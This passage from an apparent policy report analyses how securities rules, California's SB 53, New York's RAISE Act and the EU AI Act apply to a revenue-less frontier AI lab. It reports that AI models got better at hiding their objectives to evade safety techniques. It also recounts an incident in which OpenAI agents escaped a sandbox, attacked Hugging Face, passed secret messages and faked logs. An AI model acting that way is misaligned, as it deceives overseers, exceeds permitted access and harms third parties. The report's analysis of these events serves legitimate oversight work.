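Some of the risks concern internal use, the only kind of use the example lab has. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its models produce a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. If those models misbehaved, they could introduce flaws into the company's systems or the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure such problems might decline.

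The most informative passage, which changed twice in about two weeks, concerns a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published plan for managing dangerous capabilities. Roughly, Anthropic meets the threshold when AI contributes heavily to doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. Meeting it triggers further plans, such as closer recording of critical development work inside the company.

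- On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company added that it had missed such an acceleration before. It also said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports.
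- On November 10, in a second amendment, it said it had decided that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions and found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A day before the second amendment, Anthropic had published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not think the model met the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the safety report would have missed the more important one.

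Securities law probably helped prompt this disclosure. A company is liable to people who buy its shares if its registration statement is materially misleading, even if it made an honest mistake. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to keep the passage up to date. But it also had a published policy with a threshold to report on. If the example lab had never defined a threshold, it could describe the same trend vaguely or decide that investors did not need to know about it.

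Even Anthropic, according to Zinner, did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, learned more by reading an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97, just below the threshold.

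The filing was much more precise about money. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue and $17.5 billion in operating expenses. It also disclosed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A regulator could use comparable figures to see how quickly the example lab was growing, and auditors would check at least the annual ones.

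Anthropic had commercial reasons to soften what its S-1 prospectus said about danger, because a prospectus has to persuade people to buy shares as well as warn them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it did, complaining in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Most listed companies reveal far less. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related filings on Form 8-K, the notice a listed company must file soon after an important event. The filings came from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. They were almost entirely about commercial matters such as licensing agreements and cloud contracts, and hardly any reported a risk.

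The proposal would add an item for AI incidents, modelled on a 2023 rule that requires listed companies to report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. Companies would also have to discuss AI risk and governance in their annual reports. But they would judge an incident by its effect on operations, customers or financial results, and the proposal's examples include service outages and errors that require a company to compensate or help its customers. The example lab has no customers. If its model escaped its control for a day without damaging the company, the lab might reasonably conclude it had nothing to report to investors.

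### Disclosure to people who are not investors

Ann Lipton, a law professor, argued in *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020) that the law should stop treating public information about companies as a by-product of investor protection. Employees, customers, local communities and regulators have long used company filings for their own purposes, and they lose that information when large companies stay private. Lipton proposes requiring disclosure explicitly for these groups and basing its contents on what they need.

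This fits the example lab better than any of the securities proposals. The duty would not depend on a sale of shares or the number of shareholders, and a lab could not avoid reporting an accident by showing that it had cost investors nothing. But courts have spent decades defining "what investors would consider important", and there is no equivalent standard for the public as a whole. A law would have to list the facts companies must disclose, and it could face a challenge under the free-speech rules on compelled disclosure.

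Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a similar argument about Anthropic. The filing covers a wide range of harms, but mostly as risks to the company. Chakravorti suggests a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the risks to everyone else. It would cover, for instance, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

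Anthropic already has a weak disclosure duty because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance profit against the interests of those its conduct affects. Delaware law requires such a company to report periodically on how it has served those interests, but only to its stockholders. A lab organized as an ordinary corporation would not have to make this report.

British law is simpler. It requires almost every limited company to file annual accounts with Companies House, where anyone can read them for free, whether or not the company has outside investors. Google DeepMind files through DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company, even though Alphabet owns all of it and its revenue has come from other companies in the group. Its 2020 accounts showed turnover of £826 million and its first profit, £44 million, after a loss of £477 million in 2019. A large company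 must also describe its main risks, but it does not have to disclose the computing power behind a model or the results of safety tests.

The amount of detail a company must disclose depends on its size. A British private company generally counts as small if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £15 million, assets of no more than £7.5 million, and no more than 50 employees. With no revenue and 60 employees, the example lab meets only the turnover condition. It would count as medium-sized despite its billions in assets, and would have to file audited accounts that include its profits and losses.

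If it cut its staff to 50, it would become a small company. It could then normally skip the audit and keep its profit and loss account off the public register, although the second option will end once the government brings the relevant part of a 2023 Act into force. SSI, with about 50 employees, would be borderline, and Britain's Ineffable Intelligence could qualify as small if its staff and revenue are low enough. A country copying the British system for AI labs would need to require full accounts from any lab with large enough assets or annual spending, whatever its staff or revenue.

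## What enacted AI laws require before a release

Investor-protection rules cover safety only incidentally, but a few governments have passed laws aimed directly at dangerous AI models. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California, New York and the EU all set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, and the example lab's model exceeds all three. But most of the duties also depend on revenue or a release, and the lab has neither.

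### California's two tiers

*SB 53* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (enacted text reproduced by GovBuddy, 2025). That total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training in stages.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. The example lab therefore became a frontier developer on the first day of its training run. A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any company that controls it, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it.

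The example lab is in the lower tier unless one of its 25 funds controls it and has large revenues. The Act doesn't define gross revenue, so a regulator might try to count interest, but even $10 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $400 million a year, which is below the threshold. If a company the size of Meta bought the lab, the lab would immediately become a large frontier developer, even if its staff and model stayed the same.

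All frontier developers have three main duties, whatever their revenue. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act also protects certain employees who report dangers, including at labs with no revenue.

The transparency report is required only when a lab "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition leaves out access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so the example lab could hire outside testers without triggering the duty. It could probably also let a fund try the model before investing, by arguing that the fund was evaluating it. A pilot with a few paying companies would count as deployment. Even then, a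 lab in the lower tier would have to report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and nothing about safety tests.

The rule on false statements is more useful, because it doesn't depend on a release or on anyone buying shares. The example lab could break it by falsely telling a newspaper that its model could not reach the internet, even if no investor relied on the claim. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. As with securities fraud, though, a lab can comply most easily by saying nothing.

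### What only large developers owe

Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which documents how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. It covers ten subjects, several of which concern unreleased models. The developer must describe how it secures the weights of those models, how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

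A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. This duty best fits the example lab, whose only model is used internally, but it doesn't apply to that lab.

The duty is also weaker than it looks for the companies it covers, because they must summarise "any assessment" they make, but the Act sets no minimum standard for one. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, warn that such a rule gives companies an incentive to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. The framework limits this problem, because a large developer has to explain how it assesses internal risk and then do what it has promised. However, the developer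 decides what to promise and can commit to little.

The summaries are confidential. State records law doesn't apply to them, and the Office must allow access only to staff who need to see them. The Act expressly lets the Office pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but has no matching provision for the summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because a state may first learn of something that matters for national security from internal-use assessments.

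### What counts as a critical safety incident

The example lab does have to report critical safety incidents. It has 15 days after discovering one, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office's reporting form must include whether the incident involved internal use, so the legislature clearly had unreleased models in mind. But the definition is narrow. It covers four events:

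- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

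A risk counts as catastrophic only if a model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

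If thieves copied the example lab's weights, the lab would not have to report the theft to California unless someone was later hurt, even though an early warning might let the authorities find the thieves first. If the model escaped onto a stranger's servers for a week, the lab would not have to report that either, unless the escape injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or involved deception that met the fourth definition.

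### How the revenue line got into SB 53

California's legislature nearly passed a law that would have treated the example lab like its bigger competitors. An earlier draft of SB 53 defined a "large developer" by computing power. During 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups. A September analysis by the committee, *SB 53* (2025), listed further changes meant to satisfy opponents, including an increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million.

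The increase made no difference to the example lab, which is below any revenue threshold and became exempt when the committee first added one. The September changes did weaken the bill in other ways that matter for internal use. They required the main safety document only from large developers, replaced public disclosure of internal risk assessments with confidential summaries, narrowed some incident categories to events that cause harm, and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

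The legislature had reasonable grounds for using a revenue threshold. The Act's findings say it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and in 2025 nearly every company that could afford such a large training run also had substantial sales, either its own or its parent's. Revenue was also easy to check. The example lab, however, has the resources without the sales. The legislature foresaw that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and noted that it might then need to pass another law.

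SB 53 also doesn't require a frontier developer to tell the state that it has become one. If the example lab has no reportable incident and never deploys its model, California may not know that the Act covers it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The example lab spends $100 million on computing in less than three weeks, so its model very probably met both thresholds.

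Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the cost test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The cost test would have covered the example lab because it measured what a company spends.

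The amended text, Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's definitions of a frontier model, both tiers of developer, deployment and a critical safety incident almost word for word. From January 1, 2027, the example lab will therefore have the same obligations in New York that it already has in California, with a few differences.

Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The clock starts when the developer decides that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, so the example lab could not delay its report until an internal investigation finished. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which has long enforced cybersecurity rules against banks and insurers.

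The Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". This includes an unreleased model that a lab trains or runs in the state, although DWT describes the scope more narrowly, as covering developers who make their models available in New York. If all of the example lab's staff and computers are in California, the Act does not apply to it.

New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or runs a frontier model in the state. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. This would be new information about a lab like SSI, whose full list of investors is not public. But the duty applies only to developers above the revenue threshold, so it leaves out the private labs the public knows least about. The example lab's list might also contain only the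 founders and a few early funds, because its average investor put in $400 million, which buys 1.25% of the company at its latest valuation.

New York gives the regulator more control over summaries of internal-use risk. A developer needs the office's agreement to report less often than every three months, and the office can share the summaries with other parts of government. Again, only large developers have to provide them.

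New York's office has a general power to make rules, which matters for a lab with no revenue. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. The New York office can't change the revenue threshold, which is set by statute, but it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", and those words aren't limited to large developers. It might therefore require every frontier developer to notify it of a training run, or to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt. A lab would probably challenge such a rule by arguing that the legislature deliberately kept the heavier duties for large companies. The outcome is hard to predict, but this is the only way under the two state laws that a regulator might reach the example lab without new legislation.

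### When the EU AI Act applies to an unreleased model

The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold, and its computing threshold is ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The example lab's model took 30 times that. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

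These duties would suit the example lab well, but it may not be a provider. Under the European Union (2024) regulation, a provider is someone who develops a general-purpose model or an AI system and "places it on the market", or who puts an AI system into service under its own name. A lab places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free trial for one company in Paris would count. Running the model for the lab's own researchers doesn't obviously count, because the lab isn't supplying it to anyone else.

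The same problem affects the duty to notify. A provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 training operations, or after it learns that the model will. A developer normally plans its training compute in advance, so a lab planning a European launch might have to notify the Commission months before the model is finished. A lab with no plans for Europe can argue that it will never be a provider and so has no duty to notify.

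The Act also exempts some research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. A lab that uses its model only to build a better one would rely on both exemptions.

### How lawyers disagree about internal use

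Matteo Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and much depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained network, and a system is the usable product built around it, with an interface and often other tools.

The best argument for covering the example lab has several steps:

1. The lab runs its model as agents that write code and plan experiments. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, according to the European Commission.
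2. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU, so a lab can put a system into service without having any customers.
3. When a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model normally counts as placed on the market too. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes this view.
4. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the Commission does not extend it to models with systemic risk, and the example lab's model is far over that threshold.

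Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports the last step. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The opposing argument relies on the Act's operative articles. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that put AI *systems* into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing on the market. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior, acknowledges this difficulty in its summary of the arguments. If the wording was deliberate, a company could use a model internally for years without having to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create duties that its articles lack, and the Commission's answers are guidance that a court may reject. Recital 97 also partly supports this argument,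 since it excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

The research exemptions may give the example lab only limited protection. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external, so it would protect the lab while it experiments with the model, but not once agents are doing its daily engineering work. Article 2(6) requires research to be the *sole* purpose, and a company whose investors expect a return on $10 billion might struggle to show that it has no other.

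Proving that internal systems are covered would not be enough, even though the wording on systems is clearer. The heavier duties for systems mostly concern specific uses such as hiring and credit, which have little to do with a research lab. The duties on dangerous capabilities and serious incidents apply to models, where the legal argument for coverage is weaker.

Location alone may settle whether the Act applies. If the example lab's staff and computers are all in the United States, and nobody in the EU uses what its agents produce, the Act almost certainly doesn't apply. If engineers in a Berlin office work with the agents every day, the answer is unsettled, and the view of the Commission, which enforces the model duties, would matter a great deal.

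### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks and to protect its weights. These commitments apply throughout the model's life, including during development, well before a release.

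The Code also covers internal use. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report that describes, among other things, how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A regulator could learn from this how much a company was already using AI to build AI. But the report is tied to a release, so the example lab could avoid writing one by keeping its model internal. It could also choose not to sign the Code.

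### The example lab's duties today

| Duty | California (in force) | New York (from January 1, 2027, if the lab trains or runs its model there) | European Union (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a regulator that the model exists | no such duty | no, revenue too low | disputed; probably not if the lab operates only in the US |
| Publish a safety framework | no, revenue too low | no, revenue too low | no; signing the Code is voluntary |
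| Publish a transparency report | not until it deploys the model | not until it deploys the model | no |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | no, revenue too low | no, revenue too low | no separate duty; risk assessment disputed |
| Report serious incidents | **yes**, within 15 days | **yes**, within 72 hours | disputed; probably not if the lab operates only in the US |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | **yes** | **yes** | no comparable rule |

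As of December 2026, the example lab has two clear duties from this list, both under California law. Neither requires it to publish or send anything unless something goes badly wrong, and SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

### The first year of SB 53

OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face has been the most important test of SB 53 so far. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' role five days later. At a state Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* reaches the same conclusion for the New York and Illinois laws.

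Arnold and Llerena thought the answer was less certain when they examined the incident in July. Nobody had been injured, so only the category on deception could apply. It required that the models had deceived their developer, which was unclear at the time. The deception also had to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and this condition was arguably met because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception. The hardest condition to meet was that the episode had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack's limited damage fell far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

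Later evidence strengthened the case for a report. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faked logs are hard to describe as anything but deception. Snow had testified before these findings came out, but the Office kept the same position in a later statement to Mission Local. A spokesperson said SB 53 was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

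Drafters should avoid the definition's wording, because either the state is right that it excludes a case in which hundreds of agents broke out of a test, attacked another company and hid what they had done, or the responsible office has misread its own law. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public until they have the details that a report is supposed to provide.

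The public found out anyway, because Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI chose to explain it. A secretive lab might have kept quiet, and Hugging Face would then have known that an AI agent had broken in, but perhaps not whose it was.

The frameworks have been tested less thoroughly. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI released a model without following its own framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, complained that OpenAI seemed to be blaming ambiguous criteria instead of admitting a breach. The allegation is unproven, but critics could make it only because OpenAI had published a framework they could compare with its conduct. The example lab has no such framework, and the law doesn't require it to have one.

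Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is partly because the reports are confidential. The Office's first public summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed, is due from January 1, 2027.

Support for a stronger law has grown since the attack. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August to expand it. An expert told Fortune that expanding the law could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That possible advantage matters when a large company offers to help draft rules for smaller ones, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

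In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, and they reported on November 18. Under their plan, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require reports on more kinds of incident (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would undergo independent testing during training and development as well as deployment. If the legislature adopted the plan as worded, the example lab would have to comply long before any release, regardless of its revenue.

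The recommendations are not yet law. A California bill normally takes effect in the January after it passes, but it can take effect sooner if it includes an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would therefore usually bind labs from January 2028.

The revenue threshold may come up for discussion sooner. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list which companies the law covers among the decisions that will shape it for years. The Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the Act's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether "large frontier developer" still describes "well-resourced" developers, and whether outsiders can verify who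 is covered. A lab that has raised $10 billion is well-resourced by any ordinary standard, but the department can only recommend changing the test, and the legislature would have to make the change.

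## Choosing which labs are covered

Most duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to the example lab because it has no revenue. A legislature that wants to cover such a lab fully needs another coverage test, or a combination of tests. The main candidates are revenue, training compute, spending on AI development, valuation or money raised, and demonstrated capability. These tests start to apply at very different points in a lab's history, and a lab would try to avoid each one differently.

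### Revenue

A revenue test measures how much a company sells, which officials can check against accounts or tax returns. Revenue roughly tracks how many people use the company's products and how easily the company can pay for compliance. It provides no information about a model the company has not released.

SB 53's $500 million threshold is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a lab that began selling in February 2027 and earned $600 million by December would stay in the lower tier until January 2028. A lab could stay there longer by postponing a launch, or by letting a partner use its model in return for computing power instead of cash.

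The test can also cover the wrong companies. Chilson (2025) notes in *More on SB 53* that the threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them would become a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model, though few are likely to train one because licensing a model is much cheaper. Chilson also warns that firms may limit their growth to stay under a threshold, as French companies do to stay under 50 employees.

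### Training compute

Training compute is a measure of the model, so a law can use it whether or not the developer has customers. According to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly simple to define, measure and verify. A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, so a law can apply from the first day.

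The example lab's figure of 3×10^26 operations could come from a run like this:

1. The lab has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Together they could perform 10^20 operations a second.
2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% utilisation, the cluster really performs 4×10^19 operations a second.
3. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.
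4. Multiplying the two gives about 3.1×10^26 operations.

This cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 on the third day and the American threshold of 10^26 on the 29th.

If the lab's researchers find a method that produces an equally capable model with a quarter of the operations, the same cluster finishes in less than 23 days, after about 7.8×10^25 operations. The new model is as dangerous as the old one, but it falls below a threshold of 10^26. A rival that used the efficient method from the start would never become a frontier developer under California's law. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is harder to avoid, because a method would have to be about 31 times as efficient as the original to bring the original run below it.

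*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a similar case involving o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and such models improve when they have more computing power for reasoning. A training threshold doesn't count that computing power. If the example lab spent the 90 days after training running its agents on the same 100,000 chips, it could use nearly as many operations as it did in training, and none of them would count toward the threshold.

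Caputo (2025) argues more broadly that rules based on very large pretraining runs, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, will become less effective as companies find other ways to improve their models. One such way is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs.

A statute also has to settle what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several open questions, and the example lab's cluster shows how much can depend on them:

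- If a run fails and the lab has to repeat ten days of work, the repeated part takes about 3.5×10^25 operations. Counting it could put a smaller run over the threshold.
- If the lab uses one model to write training data for another, the law could count the operations spent on writing or leave them out.
- If a model keeps learning while it is in use, as the rumors about SSI's first model suggested, training has no clear end.

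Another problem arises when a lab builds on another company's model. Suppose a lab downloads a free model that took 9×10^25 operations to train, then adds 2×10^25 of its own. The total is above the threshold, though the lab did less than a fifth of the computation. Chilson reads SB 53 as placing no duties on a company that customises someone else's model. But the Act counts "the original training run" along with later fine-tuning, so it could also be read as covering that company. A drafter should specify which reading is intended.

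Compute thresholds can also become too broad. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 will by 2030. When the Biden administration chose that threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it.

Some bills have set a minimum training cost, usually $100 million, to try to prevent this. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the example lab's run would cost about $430 million, and a run of exactly 10^26 operations about $140 million. If the price halved, the smaller run would cost about $70 million and fall outside the law. A cost test therefore removes cheap models from coverage as hardware improves, which helps small developers but relies on cheap models being safe.

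### Spending on AI development

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The example lab spends twice that on computing alone. Because the text includes planned spending, it could cover a lab on January 1 of the first year it plans to spend more than $1 billion, before it has trained anything large.

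One argument for covering whole companies is that many of the risks at a frontier lab don't belong to any one model. An insider might sabotage the lab's safety systems, for instance, or a foreign government might steal a training method and build its own model. Dozens of small models working together might be more dangerous than one big one. A law that covers the whole company can address all of these risks, and it doesn't have to define when an altered model becomes a new one.

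American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation goes product by product, which suits a medicine that takes years to develop and then stays the same. The approach used for banks and insurers suits the example lab well, because its one model is likely to change every few weeks and the methods behind it may be as valuable to a thief as the weights.

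A spending test misses a small team that builds something dangerous cheaply, and it can cover a company that spends heavily but achieves little. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that it may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to companies far behind the frontier. Planned spending is also hard to prove unless the law specifies what counts as evidence, such as a board-approved budget or a signed computing contract.

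*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a complete draft statute with a similar test. Once a developer and its affiliates have spent $1 billion on AI research and development within 36 months, the developer must publish a safety and security framework that also covers internal use. This duty has no revenue condition. A separate duty to publish how a model is meant to behave applies to developers with 25 million monthly users or with language models designed for children, so it wouldn't affect the example lab.

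Two details in Ball's draft could let a private lab delay or escape the framework. The first is that the draft counts spending as US accounting rules recognise it, and those rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If a lab bought $1 billion of chips and wrote them off over five years, it could argue that only $200 million counted in the first year.

The other detail is the deadline, which gives a newly covered developer 120 days to publish after its *audited* accounts first show that it has passed the threshold. If the example lab began spending $2 billion a year in January 2027, it would reach $1 billion around the end of June. Its auditors might sign the 2027 accounts in April 2028, which would make the framework due in August, more than a year after the lab passed the threshold. If a private lab commissioned no audit, the 120 days might never begin. A drafter could avoid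 the problem by counting from the day spending passes the threshold and requiring the lab to keep monthly records.

A chipmaker or cloud company may supply a lab with computing at a discount or in return for shares. The law should count that computing toward the lab's spending at its market price, because otherwise the best-connected labs would appear to spend the least.

### Valuation and money raised

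A test based on valuation or money raised can cover a lab before it has spent anything. SSI raised $1 billion about three months after its founding, and Discovery Loop and Ineffable Intelligence each raised more than that in their first rounds. A $1 billion spending test would not cover either of those two labs until the lab had spent most of its money.

The money a lab has raised is a better measure than its valuation, given the problems with the Senate's $700 million test. A lab that uses Regulation D already reports the amount of each round on Form D. The law would need to count loans, convertible notes and computing power received in exchange for shares as money raised, or labs would switch to those forms of funding.

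Either measure needs a further condition about AI, or it would cover battery makers and biotech firms. Both also miss a lab that a rich parent company funds from its own profits. Money raised shows only that a company could soon train a large model, so it is a better basis for a light duty, such as telling a regulator that the lab exists, than for requiring a full safety framework.

### Demonstrated capability

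The other tests are all proxies for legislators' real concern, which is what a model can do. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. EU law already relies partly on capability. A developer whose model is above 10^25 operations can try to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the European Commission can classify a model below that level as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

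Such a test would cover an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold and exempt a large model with weak abilities. But it is much harder to apply, because a model's abilities are most difficult to judge during training and experts disagree about which results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought it under the law. A lab could also test carelessly, or stop before it found the model's limits.

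Only the lab can test an unreleased model, so if coverage depended on capability, a regulator would need access to the model to find out whether the law entitled it to that access. Capability therefore works better as a reason to add duties for a lab that another test already covers. A June 2026 House bill takes roughly this approach by requiring frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

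### Combining tests with "or" and "and"

Most proposals use more than one test, and whether a model must meet all of them or only one can matter more than the thresholds themselves. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) shows this with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train *or* that should perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The final version covered a model that took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. Coverage would have grown under the May version as models became more efficient, but shrunk under the final version as computing became cheaper.

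Anthropic's proposals have the same wording problem. In July 2025, its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* suggested limiting disclosure duties to the largest developers, and gave as example thresholds annual revenue of about $100 million or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. Anthropic's outline, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would exempt start-ups "based on either an annual revenue or aggregate R&D expenditure threshold". A legislature could follow that advice with a spending threshold, which would cover the example lab, or with a revenue threshold like the one California chose in September 2025, which would exempt it.

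In June, Anthropic (2026) published a longer framework that removes the ambiguity. It would cover a developer whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The example lab uses 30 times the threshold for compute and spends twice the threshold for research and development, so it would be covered despite having no revenue. Under the framework, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and a capability threshold could be added later.

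Anthropic has an interest in this design. Any plausible test would cover the company, so including labs without revenue burdens possible rivals without adding to Anthropic's own obligations. That is a reason to look closely at the details, but the test is sound.

### The FRONTIER Act

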